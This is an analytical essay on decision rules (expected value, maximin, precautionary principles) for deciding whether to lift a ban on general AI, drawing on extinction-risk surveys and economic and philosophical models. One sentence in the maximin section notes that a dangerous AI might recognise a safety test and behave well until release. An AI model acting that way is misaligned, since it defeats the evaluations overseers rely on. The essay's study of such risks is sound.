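# Maximin, minimax regret and precautionary rules for deciding when to lift a ban on general AI

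## What has to be decided, and what is not known?

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not have. Its best-known rule, expected value, weights each possible result by its probability. Other rules do not need probabilities. Maximin compares the worst result that each option can bring. Minimax regret compares what an option yields with what the best option would have yielded. Precautionary principles call for protection against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Much of the argument over these rules has concerned the environment and nuclear power, but they apply just as well to artificial intelligence.

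Suppose that governments have banned general AI, meaning AI that acts autonomously across most kinds of task, including superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The ban allows narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays. The ban's supporters fear a catastrophe, either human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. People cannot agree how likely that catastrophe is, and someone will eventually propose lifting the ban.

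### The three options

The decision maker, which could be one government or many acting together, can lift the ban on general AI now, keep it, or test a system first and lift the ban only if the system passes. Testing requires a prototype, so the third option assumes that the ban exempts one kept under containment and that the containment holds.

Lifting the ban now would be irreversible if it led to human extinction or to people losing control to AI systems, because nobody could then pass or enforce a new ban. Otherwise, a parliament could pass the same ban again a year later. Some AI researchers now think such a catastrophe could happen soon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very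 near term".

Even without a catastrophe, a lifted ban may be hard to restore. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that a ban on research into more capable AI would need the whole world to agree, although each party wants the benefits for itself. They think accidents are among the likelier triggers for such an agreement. If so, a second ban might have to wait for an accident, and an accident with general AI might itself be catastrophic.

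They also doubt that development would stop at a safe system, since developers will keep building stronger ones as long as those in use are safe. Small risks add up over time. A 0.1% chance of destruction each year, independent from year to year, comes to about 63% over a thousand years. Lifting the ban therefore means accepting repeated risks rather than a single one, and a test that one system has passed is little evidence that the next is safe.

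Keeping the ban is only partly reversible. A government that keeps it this year can lift it next year, but people will have lost whatever general AI would have done for them in the meantime, including any cure that would have reached a patient in time. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the survival-stories paper, describes a less obvious harm. Grossi imagines an alarming accident that pushes humanity towards a ban. AI research loses its funding, and a powerful system emerges anyway, more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself. By then the methods for controlling AI are out of date, so the attempted ban has made the danger worse. He compares this with nuclear power, where on his account the big accidents cut off research that might have produced safer reactors and left the world running old ones.

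That is a story, not a measurement, and it concerns a ban that fails rather than one a government lifts on purpose. A ban that allows narrow tools could also allow research on control. Still, a government that waits ten years will face a different decision from the one it faces today.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

The terms for what a decision maker does not know come from two economists. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article. He did not count roulette as uncertain, but he did count the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. About such things, he wrote, "we simply do not know". Grossi, who takes his definition from both men, finds the distinction philosophically doubtful because uncertainty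 is a kind of risk, but the distinction has become standard in economics and decision theory.

For the ban, it helps to distinguish four states of knowledge. Under risk, the decision maker knows the odds, as a casino does. With a probability range, it knows only bounds, for example that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, and the evidence does not favour any figure within that range. Under deep uncertainty, it can list the possible outcomes, but their probabilities are unknown or disputed. Under ignorance, it cannot list all the possible outcomes. The boundaries between these states are gradual. A range of 2% to 2.1% is practically the same as risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is hardly better than deep uncertainty.

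People facing a new technology usually do not know what it will lead to. Engineers in the eighteenth century developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephony. Grossi uses both examples to argue that nobody can be sure of having listed all the ways in which AI might go well or badly. Maximin, like any rule that works from a list of outcomes, cannot account for outcomes missing from the list. The usual approach is to treat the ban as a problem of deep uncertainty and to remember that the list may be incomplete.

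### Why the probability is in dispute

Actuaries can estimate the risk of a plane crash from past crashes, but the risk of human extinction can't be estimated this way because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable. In the same interview he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

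Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, distrusts the whole exercise because it lacks a method. She told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. The same report quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, who doubts one of the routes most often mentioned, an engineered virus, because so many steps have to go right, in the right order, that failure is more likely. His objection lowers the probability of that route but provides no figure for the others.

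Estimates of the chance of catastrophe rest on opinions rather than frequencies. The best-known survey, by the research group AI Impacts, asks AI researchers for the chance that future advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is close to what catastrophe means here. In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

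Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew on. Even a perfect sample would not settle the matter, because it would measure researchers' beliefs, which are not based on any record of past cases.

Forecasters on a different panel give lower numbers. Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked its experts for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

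| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Extinction can hardly be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, yet his figure is more than twice the panel's median for 2050 in the rapid case and more than ten times its median in the slow one.

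Some of the spread in estimates comes from differing definitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median answer was 62%. A headline about "AI disaster" could report that figure or one near 1%, depending on the definition.

But people also disagree when they answer the same question. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, and specialists in the field have differed about tenfold on the risk of extinction from AI, as Kauk notes. Many AI researchers have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). This may explain part of the disagreement among them, but it does not seem to explain all of it. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute's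 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger tried to find out why. The two camps began about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. The institute expected the answer to one of the most promising short-term questions they had identified to narrow that gap by about one point.

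AI systems don't provide a neutral judgment either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks it unlikely that the models reached this agreement independently, in which case it adds nothing to the published polls. The models' training data probably include those polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like.

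A further problem with these figures is that the decision maker needs the chance of catastrophe if it lifts the ban, while general surveys ask about the future as respondents expect it, including any restrictions they expect governments to impose. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said they expected warning events to bring protective rules before the death toll could reach 10%. Their low estimates depend partly on the kind of rule that lifting the ban would remove.

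### Building the number from parts

Another approach is to split the question into smaller ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI. A technical plateau means that the science proves too hard and extremely powerful AI never arrives. A cultural plateau means that humanity bans it. With alignment, powerful AI arrives but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The three philosophers picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and destruction follows only if every slice fails. So they multiply:

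P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that failure) × P(alignment fails, given both failures) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

They then try several sets of guesses. Each percentage for the four layers below is the chance that the layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The last column is calculated from their figures and leaves the ban out of the product to show the effect of lifting it.

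| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

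Destruction in this model covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over a few thousand years, so the figures are not directly comparable with a survey about the next decade. More importantly, small disagreements grow large in this model because it multiplies the chances of four failures together. The pessimist and the strong optimist differ by a factor of nine on each of the four layers, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

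Cappelen and colleagues consider some columns of guesses better than others. They argue that each survival story faces serious difficulties, so strong optimism is out of place, and that more moderate guesses leave a risk nobody should ignore. The arithmetic gives this some support. Someone who sees a 50% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge, and who wants the total risk below 5%, has to be more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will then work, even though nobody has yet tried these methods on such systems.

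Grossi's reply criticizes the structure of the model. The moderate optimist's 50% for every layer, treated as the guess of somebody who has no idea, gives a 6.25% risk of destruction. Grossi says that the best tool for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI, and that this tool works only if alignment has worked. If half of the hoped-for success of oversight comes from such methods, a failure of alignment cuts the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%, which raises the overall risk to 9.375%. If a third of the hope for oversight rests on aligned AI and another third on a ban, the risk is about 10.4%.

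The estimated risk can also fall. There may be survival stories that nobody has thought of, so Grossi adds a catch-all layer for them and gives it 50% as well, which halves the risk to about 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each with an even chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%. The estimate therefore moves between 0.39% and 10.4% depending on how the person making it divides the survival stories into layers, even though that person has learned nothing new about AI.

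Grossi concludes that one can probably give neither a number nor a range for the chance of destruction, only a figure that depends on what one assumes about the catch-all. This goes somewhat further than his examples support. They show that an even chance is a poor stand-in for not knowing, and he calls the principle behind it controversial. Experts with evidence about particular layers might still defend an upper and a lower bound, though they would have to state their assumptions about the stories missing from the model.

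### A table to compare the rules on

The rules are easiest to compare on a single case. The numbers below are invented, and they are round so that the sums are easy to redo. Each column is a state, meaning one way the world may be, which the decision maker cannot choose.

| Option | General AI is dangerous and the test catches it | General AI is dangerous and the test misses it | General AI is safe |
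|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Test, then lift if the system passes | −5 | −1,000 | 80 |
| Keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row of the table is a choice, and each column is a way the world could turn out to be. The values measure how much better or worse things go than under a continued ban, so the bottom row is all zeros. Lifting the ban now leads to catastrophe, a loss of 1,000, if general AI is dangerous, whether or not a test would have caught the danger. If general AI is safe, lifting now gains 100. Testing first loses 5 if the test catches the danger, because the government pays for the test and keeps the ban. If the test misses the danger, the government lifts the ban and the loss is the same 1,000 as without a test. If general AI is safe, testing first gains 80, because the benefits arrive later and the government still has to pay for the test.

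The table does not include the chance that general AI is dangerous or the miss rate, which is the chance that a dangerous system passes the test. It also assumes, for simplicity, that a safe system always passes, that the prototype does no harm during the test, and that the ban holds for as long as the government keeps it. If secret projects are likely to evade the ban, the zeros in the dangerous columns should be negative. General AI might also prevent some other disaster, in which case the 100 is too low.

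The −1,000 assigned to catastrophe needs the most care. It makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as safe general AI is good. Someone who values the human future differently could reasonably write −100,000, which would change the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which lifting and keeping the ban have equal expected value. Most of the rules depend on the size of the gaps between outcomes, because they multiply the values by probabilities or subtract one value from another. Maximin needs only the ranking of the outcomes, which from worst to best are catastrophe, a wasted test, the ban as it stands, and general AI that turns out safe.

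## What does expected value recommend, and why look for another rule?

A government that goes by expected value picks the option whose probability-weighted results have the highest total. In the running table, keeping the ban always scores zero, so lifting it now is better whenever lifting has an expected value above zero.

If p is the probability that general AI is dangerous, the expected value of lifting now is:

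100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

This reaches zero when p is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, which is the break-even probability. For any benefit B from safe general AI and any loss L from a catastrophe, the formula is:

Break-even probability = B / (B + L)

A government that uses this formula only needs to know whether p is above or below 9.1%, but the published estimates fall on both sides. Lifting the ban now scores 45 if p is 5%, the median in one AI Impacts survey, and −10 if p is 10%, the median in the next. A government that relied on the median would therefore have changed its mind between the two surveys.

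If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 1%, and if the loss is 100,000, to about 0.1%. For somebody who thinks that losing the whole human future is infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero, so expected value never favours lifting the ban if there is any chance of catastrophe.

Testing first makes the exact probability less important. Suppose the miss rate is 5%. If general AI is dangerous, testing scores −5 in 95% of cases and −1,000 in the other 5%, which averages −54.75. The expected value of testing is therefore 80 − 134.75p. Testing beats lifting now when p is above about 2.1% and beats keeping the ban when p is below about 59%. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree to test, if they also agreed on the miss rate. But nobody has run such a test on general AI, so there is no record for estimating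 the miss rate either.

### Counting only people now alive

Researchers who have tried to replace the table's 100 and 1,000 with real quantities have reached very different break-even probabilities. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), gives one of the highest, 97%.

He measures everything in years of life for people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching superintelligence now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if the risk of annihilation, x, satisfies:

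(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer if the benefit is 1,360 extra years and the loss is the 40 years people would otherwise have had.

The general version of his condition allows for life getting better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If success adds only 20 years to the 40 that remain without it, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop, the cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cut-off would be 67%.

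Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because people are not safe if they decline to build it, since about 170,000 already die every day.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so his next model lets the decision maker choose a date. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year as safety research continues. With r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and the delay that gives people the longest expected life is:

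t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Putting his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 into the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
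| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk never shortens the recommended delay, but faster safety research can lengthen or shorten it. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and people die in the meantime. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The formula also implies an exit threshold, the level of remaining risk at which waiting another year stops being worthwhile. Another year makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime. These effects balance when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The threshold is about 19% if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and about 3% if it cuts the risk by half each year. Both are far below the 97% threshold that applies when the alternative is never launching, because the alternative here is a safer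 launch later.

Further versions of the model change the delays, but most are still not very long. Giving less weight to distant years favours waiting, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach general AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. This plan is closer to testing first than to keeping the ban, and a ban on building prototypes would prevent it.

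He acknowledges that the models leave out future generations and do not on their own support any particular policy. They also assume more control over the launch date than anyone has. A badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, and a short one could turn into a permanent ban. He notes that this could happen unintentionally if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades. The old and the ill, who lose more by waiting, would generally do better with an earlier launch.

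In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds the paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to the far future, and that it ignores what living people want for later generations. It also doesn't mention consent, which Haggstrom thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. He is appalled that in some cases the model's best option is to launch immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the simplest timing model, this is the best option only if safety research cuts the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so that waiting gains almost nothing.

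The complaint about future generations is about what the calculation should include, and Bostrom would accept much of it. He cites his own 2003 paper to show that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity's whole future if they lower the risk of extinction. The complaint about consent is harder to answer by adjusting the numbers, because a gamble can have a high expected value even if the people who might die have not agreed to it. Haggstrom also predicts that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. This is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it.

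### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists usually measure the gain from AI in consumption, the goods and services that people can afford. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. He asks how long a planner acting for everyone would let it run.

His answer depends on the value of staying alive. He estimates that in the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the AI brings ten percentage points of growth for each percentage point of extinction risk.

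How soon that point comes depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

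Jones made up the yearly risk, and his result is very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, each percentage point of risk brings only five points of growth. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts the AI, even at a risk aversion of 1.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a single gamble at the start. Either AI takes over the economy and makes it grow much faster, or it kills everyone immediately. Without the gamble, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. With a successful AI growing the economy by 30% a year, and a planner who gives each later year 3% less weight, the highest risk worth accepting is:

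| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The two economists think a risk aversion above 1 fits most of the empirical estimates. At 1.5, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction only if it took at least 196 years to do so. They also advise caution about their results, because their model uses the same number to describe how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether one number can describe both.

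### Why the answers are so far apart

If everyone agreed on a 10% chance of immediate extinction, Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching would favour launching, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse at a risk aversion of 1.5. Agreeing on the probability would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about how much the good outcome is worth.

Much of the gap arises because, when risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing in these models cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become. With Jones's numbers and a risk aversion of 2, life at today's average American consumption scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. Even infinite wealth would add only 1, while extinction would subtract 6. The break-even probability of extinction for a single gamble on infinite wealth is therefore 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%.

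Growiec and Prettner get much lower figures partly because their planner starts much closer to the ceiling, with hardly any room for improvement. Their published results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death, and the 47,000 looks like a yearly figure in dollars. If people today consumed only 50 times that level, the same equations would give an acceptable risk of about 9% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 1% at 2. The planner would still be cautious, but much less so than in the table.

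Longer lives avoid most of this problem. Jones points out that a fall in ordinary death rates is measured in the same units as extinction risk, so its value does not shrink as people get richer. He finds that large extinction risks can become acceptable if AI also extends life. Bostrom does allow extra years to lose some value as life gets longer, but applying his main setting for this directly to 40 and 1,400 years lowers the 97% cut-off only to about 93%.

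The break-even probability is therefore low for someone who values general AI mainly for the wealth it would bring, or who counts the loss of all future generations. It is high for someone who values general AI for the lives it could save and leaves future generations out. The running table's 9.1% falls between them only because of the values chosen for the table.

### Treating every state as equally likely

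Someone who has settled on values still needs a probability. An old proposal, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat all states as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. Some survey evidence suggests that people do this.

In the running case, that means a 50% chance that general AI is dangerous. Lifting the ban now scores −450. Testing with a 5% miss rate scores about 13, which narrowly beats keeping the ban, but keeping the ban is better if the miss rate rises above about 7.5%.

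How one counts the states also matters. The table has three columns, and two of them are dangerous. If each column gets a probability of one third, the chance of danger is 67% and the miss rate is 50%. Lifting the ban now then scores about −633, testing scores about −308, and keeping the ban is best. A supporter of general AI could instead divide the safe column into worlds where AI cures cancer, worlds where it doubles incomes and so on. With ten safe columns and one dangerous one, the chance of danger is 1/11, which is the break-even probability. An eleventh safe column would make lifting the ban better than keeping it.

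Dividing the states differently changes the answer here, as it changed Grossi's estimates. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one state more likely than another doesn't give us a reason to think they are equally likely. A defender could reply that some divisions are more natural than others. The symmetry of a coin or die shows how to divide the states, but general AI has no such symmetry.

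### Does everyone already have a probability?

Some economists think the problem does not arise. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, wrote in 1976 that he did not believe in the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Savage treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she had a probability for every state and maximised expected value, measured in terms of what she wants. One condition is that if she would prefer option A to option B after learning that general AI was safe, and also after learning that it was dangerous, she should prefer A before she finds out which is true.

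If Savage and Friedman are right, a government that must either lift the ban or keep it reveals by its choice how probable it thinks danger is. With the values in the table, lifting the ban means acting as if the chance of danger were below 9.1%, and keeping it means acting as if the chance were higher. The objection that maximin requires infinite risk aversion also depends on this view, because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities and ignores them.

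Sunstein accepts that choices can reveal probabilities of this kind, but he denies that this eliminates uncertainty. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that does not mean the dogs know the odds. Knight was writing about objective probabilities, which personal ones do not supply. Sunstein gives the example of an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green, in undisclosed proportions. A player's bet on a colour does not reveal what is in the urn.

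The political theorist Jon Elster argues that being able to get a probability out of a person, which one can always do, does not show that it is rational to rely on it. A political scientist could probably name a chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would consider acting on that number.

Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief to revise as evidence comes in, can accept most of this. For them, a player's probability describes the information she has about the urn and doesn't imply that she knows what it contains. She still has to decide whether to bet. A government also has to decide about the ban, since refusing to name a probability leaves the ban in place. Elster's Norwegian example is easier to dismiss because no decision depends on it today. If a decision worth billions depended on Norwegian democracy in the year 3000,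 an adviser who refused to say whether 1% or 99% was closer would be little help.

Bayesians can also reply that a poor starting guess need not matter for long. In one of his models, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk. If a system passed one test at those starting levels, Bayes' rule would lower the average risk to about 20%. More passes would lower it further, and people who began with different guesses would gradually move closer to agreement.

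This works well when evidence is plentiful. Evidence about extinction from AI is scarce, and when the Forecasting Research Institute brought forecasters together to debate the risk, their views barely converged. Savage's conditions do not help here, because they rule out inconsistent beliefs but do not determine which consistent ones to hold. A person can satisfy every condition while putting the probability of extinction at 0.1% or at 60%.

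The conditions also apply to a single chooser, while a ban may involve many governments. Suppose that one government puts the chance of danger at 2% and another at 20%, and that no test is available. Lifting now scores 78 by the first government's estimate and −120 by the second's. If they weight the estimates equally, the combined chance is 11%, and keeping the ban is better. If they give the more optimistic estimate twice the weight, it is 8%, and lifting is better. Even if each government is consistent, they will still have to negotiate over the weights.

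Sunstein himself thinks complete uncertainty about probabilities is rare. Regulators can often at least say, for example, that a risk is between 2% and 30%. For the ban, such a range would rule out some extreme views, but expected value still wouldn't give an answer because the break-even probability of 9.1% falls within the range.

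## Does maximin keep the ban for ever?

Maximin avoids the dispute over probabilities by not using them. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in a 1950 book on making decisions from limited data. The chooser finds the worst result that each option could bring, then picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write it as:

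max over options c of [ min over states s of w(c, s) ]

Here w(c, s) is the value of option c if s is the true state. In the running table, the worst results are:

| Option | Worst result | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lift now | −1,000 | General AI is dangerous |
| Test, then lift if the system passes | −1,000 | General AI is dangerous and the test misses it |
| Keep the ban | 0 | In every state |

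Keeping the ban is the best option under maximin, and a better test would not change this. Even with a miss rate of one in a million, a dangerous system could pass, so the worst result of testing would still be −1,000. If the test never missed, the worst result would be −5, because the government might pay for a test, find that the system was dangerous and keep the ban anyway. That is still worse than the 0 from keeping the ban without testing. Testing would tie with the ban only if the test were both perfect and free.

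Suppose that the government has already run the test and the system has passed. Maximin still keeps the ban, because lifting it could still bring −1,000 and keeping it brings 0. A hundred more passes would not change either number. Maximin would also keep the ban if safe general AI were worth 100 million instead of 100. A government that used this rule to review the ban every year would always renew it, unless some evidence ruled out the dangerous states completely.

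The rule does have advantages. Governments that disagree about the chance of danger get the same answer, so they don't have to negotiate over whose estimate counts for more. Dividing the safe column into ten safe columns changed the answer when every state was treated as equally likely, but it changes nothing here because the worst results stay the same.

Savage complained in a 1951 review of Wald's book that maximin was too pessimistic. The rule gives the choice a player would make against an opponent who sees each move and then picks the most harmful state, but no such opponent picks the states of nature. General AI may be a partial exception, since a dangerous system that recognised the test could behave well until its release. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example of how odd the rule can look when less is at stake. One option yields 7 or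 6, depending on the state, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

### When the worst case might be enough

The political philosopher John Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a poor rule, but he thought that some situations call for it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Three features of a situation make maximin reasonable, in his view:

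- The choosers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In one of his examples, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Somebody who knew nothing about the odds would sensibly choose B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot. Gardiner added that the outcomes have to be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any decision by inventing a disaster.

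According to the philosopher Hopster, people who work on the precautionary principle all accept some plausibility filter of this kind. Henry Shue calls his version an anti-paranoia requirement. Carter and Peterson have a "de minimis" requirement, which excludes possibilities too improbable to matter. A catastrophe caused by general AI would pass most such filters today, since about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave it a chance of at least 10%.

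Whether the ban can ever end depends on which filter the government uses. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy or a precedent, but does not require the threat to have even a minimal probability. By that standard, the ban would stay even if tests made a catastrophe look very unlikely, as long as it remained plausible.

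A de minimis filter could allow the ban to end. Suppose a government ignores any danger with a chance below 0.1%, starts from an estimate of 10%, and uses tests with a 5% miss rate. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.55%, and a second lowers it to about 0.03%, which is below the cut-off. A government that started from 50% would need three passes.

A government could apply this rule, but it would need probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. The calculation also assumes that each new test has an independent chance of catching what the last one missed, which is doubtful if the tests all check for the same faults. And the cut-off has to apply to the total danger. Otherwise, a government could divide a 1% danger into twenty routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.05% chance, and dismiss every one.

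### Would people miss the benefits?

Two of Rawls's conditions fit the ban fairly well, because the probabilities are in dispute and few people would accept extinction. The third, that people care little about what they would give up under the ban, fits much less clearly. In his 2024 analysis of maximin, Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

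Research on how to stop superintelligence also acknowledges this loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which examines when a moratorium would be in a country's own interest, calls the possible benefits for science, medicine and productivity enormous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of the treaty it proposes.

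But the ban allows narrow tools, such as programs that search for new drugs, and these might supply much of the benefit. The table's 100 is what general AI would add to a world that already has such tools. If the tools turned out to provide nine-tenths of that benefit, lifting the ban would gain only 10, and the break-even probability would fall from 9.1% to about 1%.

Nobody has measured how much narrow tools could provide, and the amount probably varies by benefit. The life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom uses assumes medicine that does not exist, and nobody knows whether narrow tools could produce it. Rawls's condition is easier to meet for wealth, since even unlimited riches add little in Jones's model at a risk aversion of 2.

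Rawls's argument also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. A healthy person in a rich country may find life under the ban acceptable. For someone with an incurable disease, the guaranteed minimum may be death within a year. A government that uses Rawls's argument has to assume that the minimum is acceptable for both of them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition of caring little for gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The benefits of general AI could then be extraordinary without weakening the case for the ban. But people who think no gain can outweigh extinction hardly need maximin, because they would also keep the ban if they maximised expected value.

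### Is the rule trivial, extreme or rarely needed?

If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay it. Sunstein therefore considers the objection that maximin is trivial when Rawls's conditions hold. Gardiner's partial answer is that disputes about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold, so stating them at least shows people what to argue about. That answer does not help when the benefits are large, because Rawls gave no reason to use maximin in that case.

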